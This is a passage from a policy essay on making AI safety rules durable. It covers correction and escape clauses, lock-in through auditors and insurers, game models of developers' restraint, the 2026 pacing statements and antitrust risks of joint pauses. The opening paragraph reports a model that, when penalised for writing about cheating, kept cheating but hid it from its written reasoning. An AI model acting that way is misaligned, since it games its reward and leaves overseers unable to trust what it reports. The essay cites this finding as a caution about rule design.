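The strongest objection to a ratchet clause is that it locks in mistakes. Suppose a 2024 law had required developers to penalise their models for planning harmful acts in their written reasoning, which would have sounded sensible at the time. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The requirement would have made dangerous behaviour harder to detect, and a strict ratchet would have kept it in force.

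A drafter can meet this objection by adding a correction procedure, which permits a change but makes it difficult to pass off a retreat as a correction. It could have four requirements:

1. Whoever wants the change publishes the old and new texts side by side, the evidence that the rule was mistaken, and the expected effect on risk.
2. Someone who doesn't gain from the change has to consent to it, such as an evaluator that the developer can't dismiss.
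3. The change takes effect only after a waiting period, perhaps 90 days, so that critics can respond.
4. The new safeguard is at least as protective as the old one against the same danger.

Existing AI rules satisfy parts of the list. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both require developers to publish a justification, but allow them to do so up to 30 days after the change. Anthropic logs every revision of its policy and publishes marked-up texts for several of them. As of May 2026, its list had none for version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite for which a marked-up text would have been most useful. In April, Anthropic's oversight trust gained the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. It would be fairly natural to require those reviewers' consent before weakening a safeguard, but Anthropic hasn't given them that role.

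The fourth requirement has a precedent in section 172 of the Clean Air Act. Even if the EPA relaxes a national air quality standard, areas that had not met the old standard must keep controls at least as strict as before.

"At least as protective" needs a test. Imagine that the old filter blocks 900 of 1,000 attacks and a new one blocks 910 of another 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is

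0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1000 + 0.91 × 0.09/1000) = 0.01 ± 0.026.

The new filter could therefore be up to 1.6 percentage points worse. A rule requiring proof of no loss would reject it, along with many other real improvements. The drafter can allow a small margin, such as two points, and require each new filter to be compared with the original so that small losses can't add up.

Sometimes a safeguard should be removed without a replacement because the danger turned out not to exist. A strict version of the fourth requirement would forbid this, so the outside body could have the power to waive that requirement, based on published evidence about the danger itself. If a rule is causing harm, 90 days is too long to wait. The outside body could suspend the rule immediately, with the suspension expiring unless the body renews it. The FRONTIER Act sets similar limits on emergency orders restricting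 dangerous models. Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the government can renew a final order only after making a new finding.

A correction procedure can fail if the outside body refuses every request, which leaves mistakes in place, or approves every request, which means the ratchet doesn't prevent loosening. Publishing each request and the reasons for the decision at least lets others see whether either is happening.

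### What an escape clause should cost

Unlike a correction, which fixes a rule that was wrong, an escape clause temporarily suspends a good rule that has become too hard to follow. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied these clauses in trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). When governments agree to keep tariffs low, they don't know how hard their industries will later press for protection. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure would have to break the agreement, and fear of this may stop governments from committing to much. But if they can suspend a commitment without giving anything up, they will do so whenever it is convenient. Rosendorff and Milner therefore argue that a government should be able to suspend its commitment temporarily, but only if it gives something up in return, such as by compensating its partners.

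A duty to finish safety testing before release illustrates this. In most years, the developer loses little by complying. In five years out of twenty, a rival is about to launch, and the developer loses 6 by waiting. In one year out of twenty, there is an emergency, such as hackers attacking hospitals, that the untested model could stop. The developer then loses 20 by waiting because the hospitals are its customers. If it openly breaks the commitment, it loses 15 through penalties and reduced trust.

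| Price of using the escape clause | When a rival is about to launch | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suspends the duty | Suspends the duty |
| 10 | Keeps the duty, because 6 is less than 10 | Suspends the duty and pays 10 |
| 18 | Keeps the duty | Breaks the commitment, because 15 is less than 18 |

The developer suspends testing in six years out of twenty if using the clause is free, and in one if the price is 10. At 18 the clause is useless, so the price should be above 6 and below 15. Anthropic's old escape clause, which the company widened in 2024, was close to free because it required little more than lobbying for regulation.

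The example works because the emergency costs the developer more than the rival does. A price separates strong pressure from weak pressure, but a bad reason can also come with strong pressure. At a frontier developer, losing a launch to a rival could easily cost more than most emergencies. If waiting costs 60 when a rival is about to launch, a price of 10 won't deter the developer from loosening the commitment, and the developer might even break it openly.

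One way to deal with this is to base the price on what the developer earns. Suppose it must hand over all its revenue from the untested model, plus a fixed fee of 2. If it suspends the duty in order to beat a rival, it hands over the 6 or the 60 it earns and ends up 2 worse off. If it does so to protect the hospitals, it avoids a loss of 20 and pays 2 plus whatever it charged them. The developer would still gain market share, which a fee on this year's revenue could not take back. An outside body should therefore also have to confirm the emergency within days, and the suspension should end when the emergency does.

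## Giving firms, auditors and officials a stake in the rule

A ratchet clause works only if somebody objects when officials ignore it. In the air conditioner case, ten states and several campaign groups were willing to sue. A drafter can create more defenders by writing the rule so that people lose money, work or influence if it is repealed. This produces lock-in, the durability a rule gains from the investments, organisations and interests that grow up around it.

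Political scientists call the wider process policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics that follow it. Paul Pierson set out the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy gives some people money and a reason to organise, and it leads people to make plans that would be expensive to undo. After the US Civil War, for example, pensions for Union veterans helped the main veterans' association grow, and the association then set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions.

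### Why airline deregulation lasted and tax reform didn't

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Patashnik followed major US reforms after Congress passed them. Two of these, airline deregulation in 1978 and the Tax Reform Act in 1986, both had the support of economists and politicians from both parties and overcame well-organised opponents.

Until 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then gave those decisions to the airlines, and closed the board a few years later. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs and bought aircraft to suit them. New companies entered the market and several old ones went bankrupt. Returning to regulation would have wasted much of this investment, and airlines no longer had a board to ask for protection.

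The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% and paid for this by ending many tax breaks. Congress raised the top rate to 31% in 1990 and 39.6% in 1993, and gradually added new breaks. Few taxpayers had built anything that depended on the simpler system. The congressional committees that grant tax breaks had kept their powers, so businesses that lost a break could ask them for another.

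Patashnik concludes that lasting reforms destroy the old network of interest groups, committees and agencies around a policy. The IBM Center for The Business of Government notes in its discussion of his book that competent administration isn't enough to make a reform last. The 1990s reform of US government purchasing is an intermediate case. Kelman (2008) reports in *How to sustain reforms* that Patashnik credits it with winning over career staff and attracting new technology suppliers. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from defending flexible purchasing.

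Tax law may also be an area where no reform lasts. Doernberg and McChesney's *On the Accelerating Rate and Decreasing Durability of Tax Reform* shows that Congress was already rewriting it more often in the 1970s and 1980s. Patashnik also knew which reforms had survived when he looked for the reasons. A drafter has to predict whether a rule will last, by asking who will have spent money relying on it after three years and which body could still grant exemptions. An AI safety rule usually needs an agency, so the drafter can't abolish one as airline deregulation did, but can limit its power to grant exemptions.

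### DuPont and the ozone layer

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a closer industrial comparison because companies came to support a rule that banned their own product. CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, spent most of the next decade opposing limits. It also looked for substitutes, but largely stopped around 1980, when new US regulation began to seem unlikely. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would switch unless a rule required it.

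DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs in 1986, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later. On 4 March 1988 the company's chief executive still refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. On 15 March a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out production completely.

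Historians broadly agree that commercial interest influenced DuPont, but disagree about what kind. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasise the profits DuPont could expect from substitutes, which few companies could make, whereas CFCs were a cheap commodity. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubts that DuPont had a lead in substitutes when it changed its position, and puts more weight on the threat of regulation. US producers feared that their government would act alone and leave foreign rivals free to sell CFCs, so an international agreement suited them better. Neither explanation is enough to account for DuPont's decision in March 1988, since its commercial position can hardly have changed in three weeks. The new evidence and the public attention it attracted must have mattered too.

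The later history is more useful for understanding durability. In 1995 Republican members of Congress introduced bills to repeal or delay the US phase-out of CFCs. The industry's trade group opposed them because its members had already paid for the switch and would have had to compete with cheap CFCs again. But some of the same companies resisted tighter rules. Many early substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs, and manufacturers that had built factories for them wanted to keep selling them as long as possible.

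DuPont was in an easier position than an AI developer. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could sell its customers something else. Frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a rule that holds a model back doesn't give them another product to sell.

### Who would miss an AI safety rule

Five groups could plausibly defend an AI safety rule.

| Group | What it would lose if the rule went | Scale in December 2026 |
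|---|---|---|
| Auditors and evaluators | Fees and access to developers' records | Small, because no US state requires audits of frontier developers before 2028 |
| Insurers | Evidence for setting prices, and safeguards that prevent claims | Small for catastrophic AI risks |
| Public AI safety institutes | Tasks, budgets and access to models | Substantial in Britain, much smaller in the United States |
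| Compliance staff | Jobs and authority within the company | Present at the large developers, but dependent on their managers |
| Large developers | A single known standard, and the cost it imposes on rivals | Already large and well organised |

Auditors have the most direct interest in the rule. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the act's main duties, including following its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. But if ten developers qualified and each paid $3 million a year, the market would be worth only $30 million a year, while the two sides in the AI debate spent about $110 million on the 2026 elections. Auditors could give legislators expert testimony, but they could not match the developers'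 spending.

The Illinois audit duty also has to survive until 2028 before anyone earns money from it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This is ordinary legal advice, but trial audits would also give auditors paying customers a year earlier. A drafter could go further by requiring a limited first audit soon after the law passes.

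California has started by organising auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) offers a mild incentive, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm may consider an audit, though the audit doesn't settle the case. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators removed the commission, whose officials would have had their own standards to defend.

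A second California law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from selling audits required for compliance with state law. An earlier version would have started the register in 2027, but the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) postpones it to 2029, so the profession will stay small for some time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how outsiders could check developers' safety and security, says the number of auditors needs to grow rapidly. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would fund 14 employees for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

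One of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, which suggests that part of the insurance industry sees a use for audits. An insurer that covers a developer's losses would want the developer to keep its safeguards. But insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, and those that do have no financial stake in the safeguards. For insurance to make safety rules harder to roll back, the law would probably have to require developers to buy it.

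Officials can defend a rule before it has many other supporters. In the 1940s, the administrators of US Social Security protected the programme from cuts when few people were drawing pensions yet. Illinois has given its emergency management agency some of the same advantages. The agency can charge large developers fees to cover its costs, so it depends less on the yearly budget. From 2029 it must also report annually and may recommend changes to the law. Britain's AI Security Institute is better staffed, but it mostly tests models by agreement with developers. It hardly relies on a legal duty, so it would lose little if one were repealed. A law could change this by naming the institute as the body that must run a particular test.

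Compliance staff know a company's weaknesses better than any outsider, but they can't easily oppose their employer. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%. The team had a stake in the promise but couldn't enforce it. Legal protection helps somewhat. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to employees who use it and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

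Large developers are the only group with enough money and influence to protect a rule by themselves. Suppose a developer has to spend $30 million to build a compliance system and $5 million a year to run it. Repeal would save it both amounts before it builds the system, but only the $5 million a year afterwards. If the rule stays, any new rival also has to spend the $30 million. If that obstacle to rivals is worth more than $5 million a year to the developer, it has a reason to support the rule.

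AI firms may be starting to gain a stake in safety rules. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, SB 315, while trade groups criticised it. MeriTalk reports that the Illinois House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and the governor signed it despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois have in effect become a national standard.

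But developers that want a single standard may be just as happy with a weaker one. At the December debate on preemption, Keith reports, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said the real question was whether there would be a "harmonized national approach". A federal ceiling would provide one and remove the Illinois audits. Illinois partly protects its audits by letting developers comply through a federal rule only if that rule requires audits at least as strict. This would keep the auditors in business if Congress left state law standing, but Congress could still override the whole act.

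### Rules that create their own opponents

Policy feedback can also weaken a rule. In *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe three ways this happens. Organised groups discover losses they hadn't expected. Politicians draw attention to losses because voters react more strongly to them than to equal gains. New alternatives appear and make the existing policy look worse than it did when legislators chose it.

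For example, the US Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 protected older people against very large medical bills, and better-off pensioners paid for much of this through a surcharge of up to $800 in the first year. The surcharge started before most of the benefits. Many of the people who paid it already had similar cover from former employers, so they saw no gain. Congress repealed the act 16 months after passing it.

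AI safety rules are vulnerable because their costs come early and their benefits are hard to see. Under Illinois' law, the first public report on incidents isn't due until January 2029, two years after the law takes effect. A drafter could require an earlier report that also counts the problems developers fixed because of the rule, such as a flaw in the security around model weights. Some details would help attackers, so the report might give only totals. Totals are less persuasive than a story about a particular failure, but they are better than publishing nothing for two years.

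Another remedy is to pay the companies that comply. Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research and for customers who use certified models, along with priority in government purchasing. He recommends these incentives mainly because they are politically feasible and could help developers discover what works. They would also give the companies that benefit a reason to defend the policy. The history of the 1986 tax act suggests that businesses fight hard for their tax breaks, which hinders tax reform but could help a safety policy survive. Arbel acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. A company could therefore relabel its ordinary research as safety research, then lobby to keep a credit that does not improve safety.

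### When the beneficiaries capture the rule

People with a stake in a rule will defend it whether or not it still does any good. Airline regulation protected the established airlines for forty years before Congress ended it in 1978. In that time, the Civil Aeronautics Board didn't let a single new company join the major carriers. Passengers paid higher fares for as long as the regulation lasted.

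An AI audit could go the same way. The Illinois auditor checks a framework that the developer wrote, so a developer could earn a perfect report for following useless procedures. The auditor would collect its fee and the developer could advertise the result, giving both a reason to oppose a stricter test. Lock-in can therefore keep a rule at the level its defenders find comfortable. Patashnik and Zelizer make a related point about Medicare, which has been very successful politically but hasn't expanded to other groups as some of its sponsors hoped.

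The concern that safety rules shield large developers from new competitors is weaker in Illinois, because only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must be audited. A small competitor can grow for years before it has to pay for an audit. The concern would be much stronger if a law required every developer to get a licence, or let existing developers write the test that newcomers had to pass.

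Drafters can reduce the risk of capture by keeping the audit market open to new entrants, which prevents a few firms from controlling supply and defending high fees. California's register is open in principle, but applicants must cover the cost of running it. The agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If only 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of this, each would owe at least $100,000 a year. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This could bring in large firms quickly, but it gives an established profession an advantage over AI specialists.

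Open entry can make audits worse if developers choose their own auditors. If one auditor in five is lenient, a developer assigned an auditor at random has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. If the developer can choose from ten, the chance that at least one is lenient is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars this only during the audit.

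There is good evidence that the way auditors are hired affects how honestly they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. The researchers assigned auditors to the others at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

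Illinois could adopt a similar arrangement fairly easily. The agency already collects fees from large developers, so legislators could let it pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to developers from an open list. A developer might be allowed to reject one candidate, for instance if the auditor also worked for a rival. Someone would also have to check the auditors. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of the proposal for wider auditing, describes a supervisor modelled on the body that inspects US accounting firms.

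Published results let outsiders judge whether the audits are worth keeping. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Under AB 1405, the auditor only has to give its report to the company it audited. Even in Illinois, a developer could redact the most important findings, although it must describe and justify what it removes.

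Schruers argues that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure. Waiting for a definition could become an excuse for indefinite delay, but audits without a clear purpose also tend to survive as empty procedures. Legislators could start with checks that auditors can already perform, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and have people who earn nothing from auditing review the results every three years. The reviewers would count the serious failures that auditors found and check whether developers fixed them. If auditors missed failures that later came to light, the legislature should change the checks before renewing the audits.

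## Rules that bind competing firms

Auditors can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but they can't stop rivals from taking its customers if it does. Anthropic gave this competitive pressure as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Anyone drafting a rule for several competitors has to consider how each would act depending on whether it expected the others to comply.

### The temptation to relax safeguards

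Suppose two firms each decide, for every new model, whether to keep their safeguards or relax them and release sooner. The table shows what one firm earns in each case, using the payoffs from Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

| | The rival keeps its safeguards | The rival relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its safeguards | R = 3 (reward for mutual restraint) | S = 0 (cost of being the only careful one) |
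| The firm relaxes them | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment, when both are careless) |

Suppose two competing firms each choose whether to be careful about safety or to relax. Each earns more by relaxing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival isn't. Both therefore relax and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI race.

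Firms that face each other repeatedly may do better. Suppose each firm keeps its safeguards until the other relaxes, and then relaxes for good. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a firm puts on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. A firm that keeps its safeguards earns

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A firm that relaxes earns T once and P in every later round, or T + dP / (1 − d). Keeping the safeguards is at least as profitable if

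d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers in the table, d must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If winning the race would raise T to 10, d must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

d depends on a firm's patience and on how likely it thinks another round is. If a firm sees a 25% chance in each round that someone will win the race outright, d can't exceed 0.75. That is high enough to sustain restraint when T is 5, but not when T is 10. Restraint may therefore fail when developers think they are close to a decisive model.

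The model also assumes that each firm notices a breach within one round. If a firm can relax for k rounds before its rival responds, d^k, rather than d, must reach the threshold.

| Rounds before the rival responds | Lowest d when T = 5 | Lowest d when T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The model also ignores differences in size between developers, and the risk that one might mistake an innocent change for a breach and end the arrangement. If the firms know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be careful in it, and cooperation can then break down in earlier rounds too. Even when d is high enough, both firms may be careless from the start, because neither gains by becoming careful alone. The payoffs count only what the firms earn, not the harm a dangerous AI model could do to other people. Two firms that agree to keep prices high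 face the same game, which is why agreements of this kind are suspect under competition law.

### When assurance is enough

Now suppose relaxing alone earns only 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid a careless developer or an accident brings harsh regulation. A firm that is sure its rival will be careful then prefers to be careful too, because that earns it 3 rather than 2. It relaxes only if it fears its rival will. Economists call this an assurance game.

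The firm's choice depends on its estimate, p, of the chance that its rival will keep the safeguards. Its expected payoff is 3p if it keeps its own and 2p + (1 − p) if it relaxes them, so it should keep them when p is above 0.5. If S, the payoff for being the only careful firm, falls from 0 to −3, p has to be above 0.8.

In an assurance game, the drafter mainly has to give firms good reason to trust one another. A common start date, public evidence of compliance and quick warnings of any breach might be enough, even without fines. These measures aren't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that is certain its rival will comply can still earn 5 by relaxing. It also needs to fear a penalty or retaliation.

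Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game can lead to a voluntary accord that is likely to fail when one of the firms has a valuable model to release. The opposite mistake can lead to heavy penalties, which could turn firms that would have complied willingly into opponents of the rule.

It is hard to tell from a company's statements which game it is in. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A firm in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but a firm that planned to cheat would say it too, because it gains when its rivals slow down. Whether the company helps build the checks that would catch it cheating is better evidence.

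### What sustains restraint

An outside enforcer can change the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, relaxing is unprofitable even in a single round if the enforcer fines every breach more than T − R. The fine must exceed 2 when T is 5 and 7 when T is 10, and must be larger still if the enforcer misses some breaches.

Real fines may be too small to deter early release. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a developer's yearly turnover. If releasing early raised turnover by 10% for four months, the developer would take in slightly more than the fine, before costs. An order to withdraw the model could deter better than a fine, because it would take away the developer's lead.

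Firms also need to be able to check whether their rivals are complying. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests using release dates, which anyone can check. Developers would first delay their next release by two weeks, then add two more weeks to the gap after each release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If one firm broke the schedule, the others could shorten their own gaps.

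Small steps fit the repeated game well, because a firm gains little by cheating on any one of them. If relaxing earns 3.5 instead of 5, d only has to be 0.2. But release dates don't show how a company uses a model internally, and a developer could use an unreleased model to build the next one. Elon Musk said in response to the pacing proposals that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

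In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. The danger rose when teams knew one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. Drafters should therefore make firms' safeguards more visible to rivals than their technical progress. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds would have to deal with this problem, perhaps by giving firms' capability scores only to an evaluator.

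Restraint is easier to maintain among fewer firms. If each firm independently has a 90% chance of complying for a year, the chance that all comply is 81% with two firms and 59% with five. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier. That would make restraint easier, but Google is hard to leave out. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model.

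An agreement also has to cover companies that don't exist yet. When the leading companies slow down, newcomers have more to gain by catching up. The agreement could apply to anyone who trains a model above a certain capability, and let newcomers join on the same terms as the original members.

Foreign rivals limit how long domestic firms can wait. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. To protect that lead, he wants tighter controls on chip exports, better security against model theft, and action against companies that train on a rival model's outputs without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

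### Matching commitments and threshold pledges

A matching commitment lets a firm offer to restrain itself without being the only one to do so, but whether it binds anyone depends on the wording. If two developers each promise to adopt a safeguard once the other has adopted it, both can keep their promises without ever adopting it. If each instead promises to adopt it once the other has made the same promise, both are bound as soon as the second one signs.

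OpenAI made an early conditional promise in its 2018 Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Helping a rival in this way is a much larger sacrifice than adopting a safeguard. But OpenAI named no project and no outside judge, so it could always conclude that a rival was not safety-conscious enough.

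A threshold pledge works in a similar way for a larger group. Firms sign whenever they like, but their duties begin only when enough others have signed. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used this method. It took effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

A threshold that requires every firm to sign gives each one a veto, while a lower threshold lets firms that don't sign gain from the others' restraint. If six developers each have an 80% chance of signing, independently of one another, all six sign only 26% of the time, while at least five sign 66% of the time. But requiring only five may be intolerable if the sixth is one of the leaders. The drafter can follow the Montreal Protocol and count size as well as signatures, for example by requiring signatories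 that together control 80% of the computing power used to train frontier models.

The drafter must also decide what happens when a firm leaves the agreement. Anthropic's current promise to match its careful competitors lapses if one competitor with a highly capable model is careless. A less abrupt clause would let the remaining firms relax their safeguards in proportion, for example by halving a waiting period instead of abolishing it. They would also keep any safeguard that is little burden to maintain on their own, such as security against theft.

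These pledges work best in assurance games, because they remove a firm's fear of acting alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm can gain by signing and then cheating, so the pledges still need inspections and penalties.

### The pacing statements of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of that automation.

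The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They also made no promises themselves. The statement matters mainly as evidence that many people inside rival companies thought a way of slowing down together would be useful. It is less clear evidence of their employers' views, although Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

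In September, after the employees had asked the government for help, the lead legislators behind the three state laws on frontier AI called on the developers to work together on pacing. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), describes coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that safety work needed time to catch up, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

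His plan had three steps, each requiring more cooperation than the one before.

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law requires it.
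3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to step 1, taking in evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Altman endorsed the essay the same day and said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. OpenAI in effect matched Anthropic, though nobody had written a matching commitment. Evaluators were also a good place to begin because they burden a company far less than a long delay and can later verify that a company is keeping to one.

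Amodei has since described another way for safeguards to spread. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete for researchers as well as customers. It probably works better for inexpensive practices that researchers can see.

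### What the developers did next

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work as an embedded evaluator. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

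Six people can't examine everything at a company whose AI models write most of its code. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that the six would spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents, and he called the arrangement a pilot. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes what developers have done but writes that they have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A rival relying on METR's findings would need to know what the evaluators could not see.

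Step 2 has gone more slowly. OpenAI was discussing safety with Anthropic and Google by September, but none of them had announced a shared limit on the pace of development by the start of December. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its next model and imposed its 14-day wait on using new models to build later ones. According to Freedom Bunker, it also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

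Amodei now wants Congress to impose the same kind of limit on everyone. His outline, published on 30 November, would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and the government could block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*.

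Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, if acting alone hurts developers less than they fear, they may face an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma over some safeguards.

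No federal enforcer is available yet. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

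Developers that agree to delay their models may break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, under the "rule of reason". But they treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like one because the developers agree to stop producing something.

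Felstead uses a scheme from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) to show how the risk depends on the design. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

| Version of the scheme | What developers promise one another | Antitrust risk |
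|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Nothing | Low |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | To pause when a member's model fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor | Nothing directly, but one firm's failure can stop the others | Lower, but still significant |
| A statute requires the pause | Nothing | Mostly removed |

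A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for leaving make a pause more credible, but they also help to prove that the firms unlawfully agreed to restrict output. A drafter who makes a private agreement more durable may therefore make it easier to attack in court.

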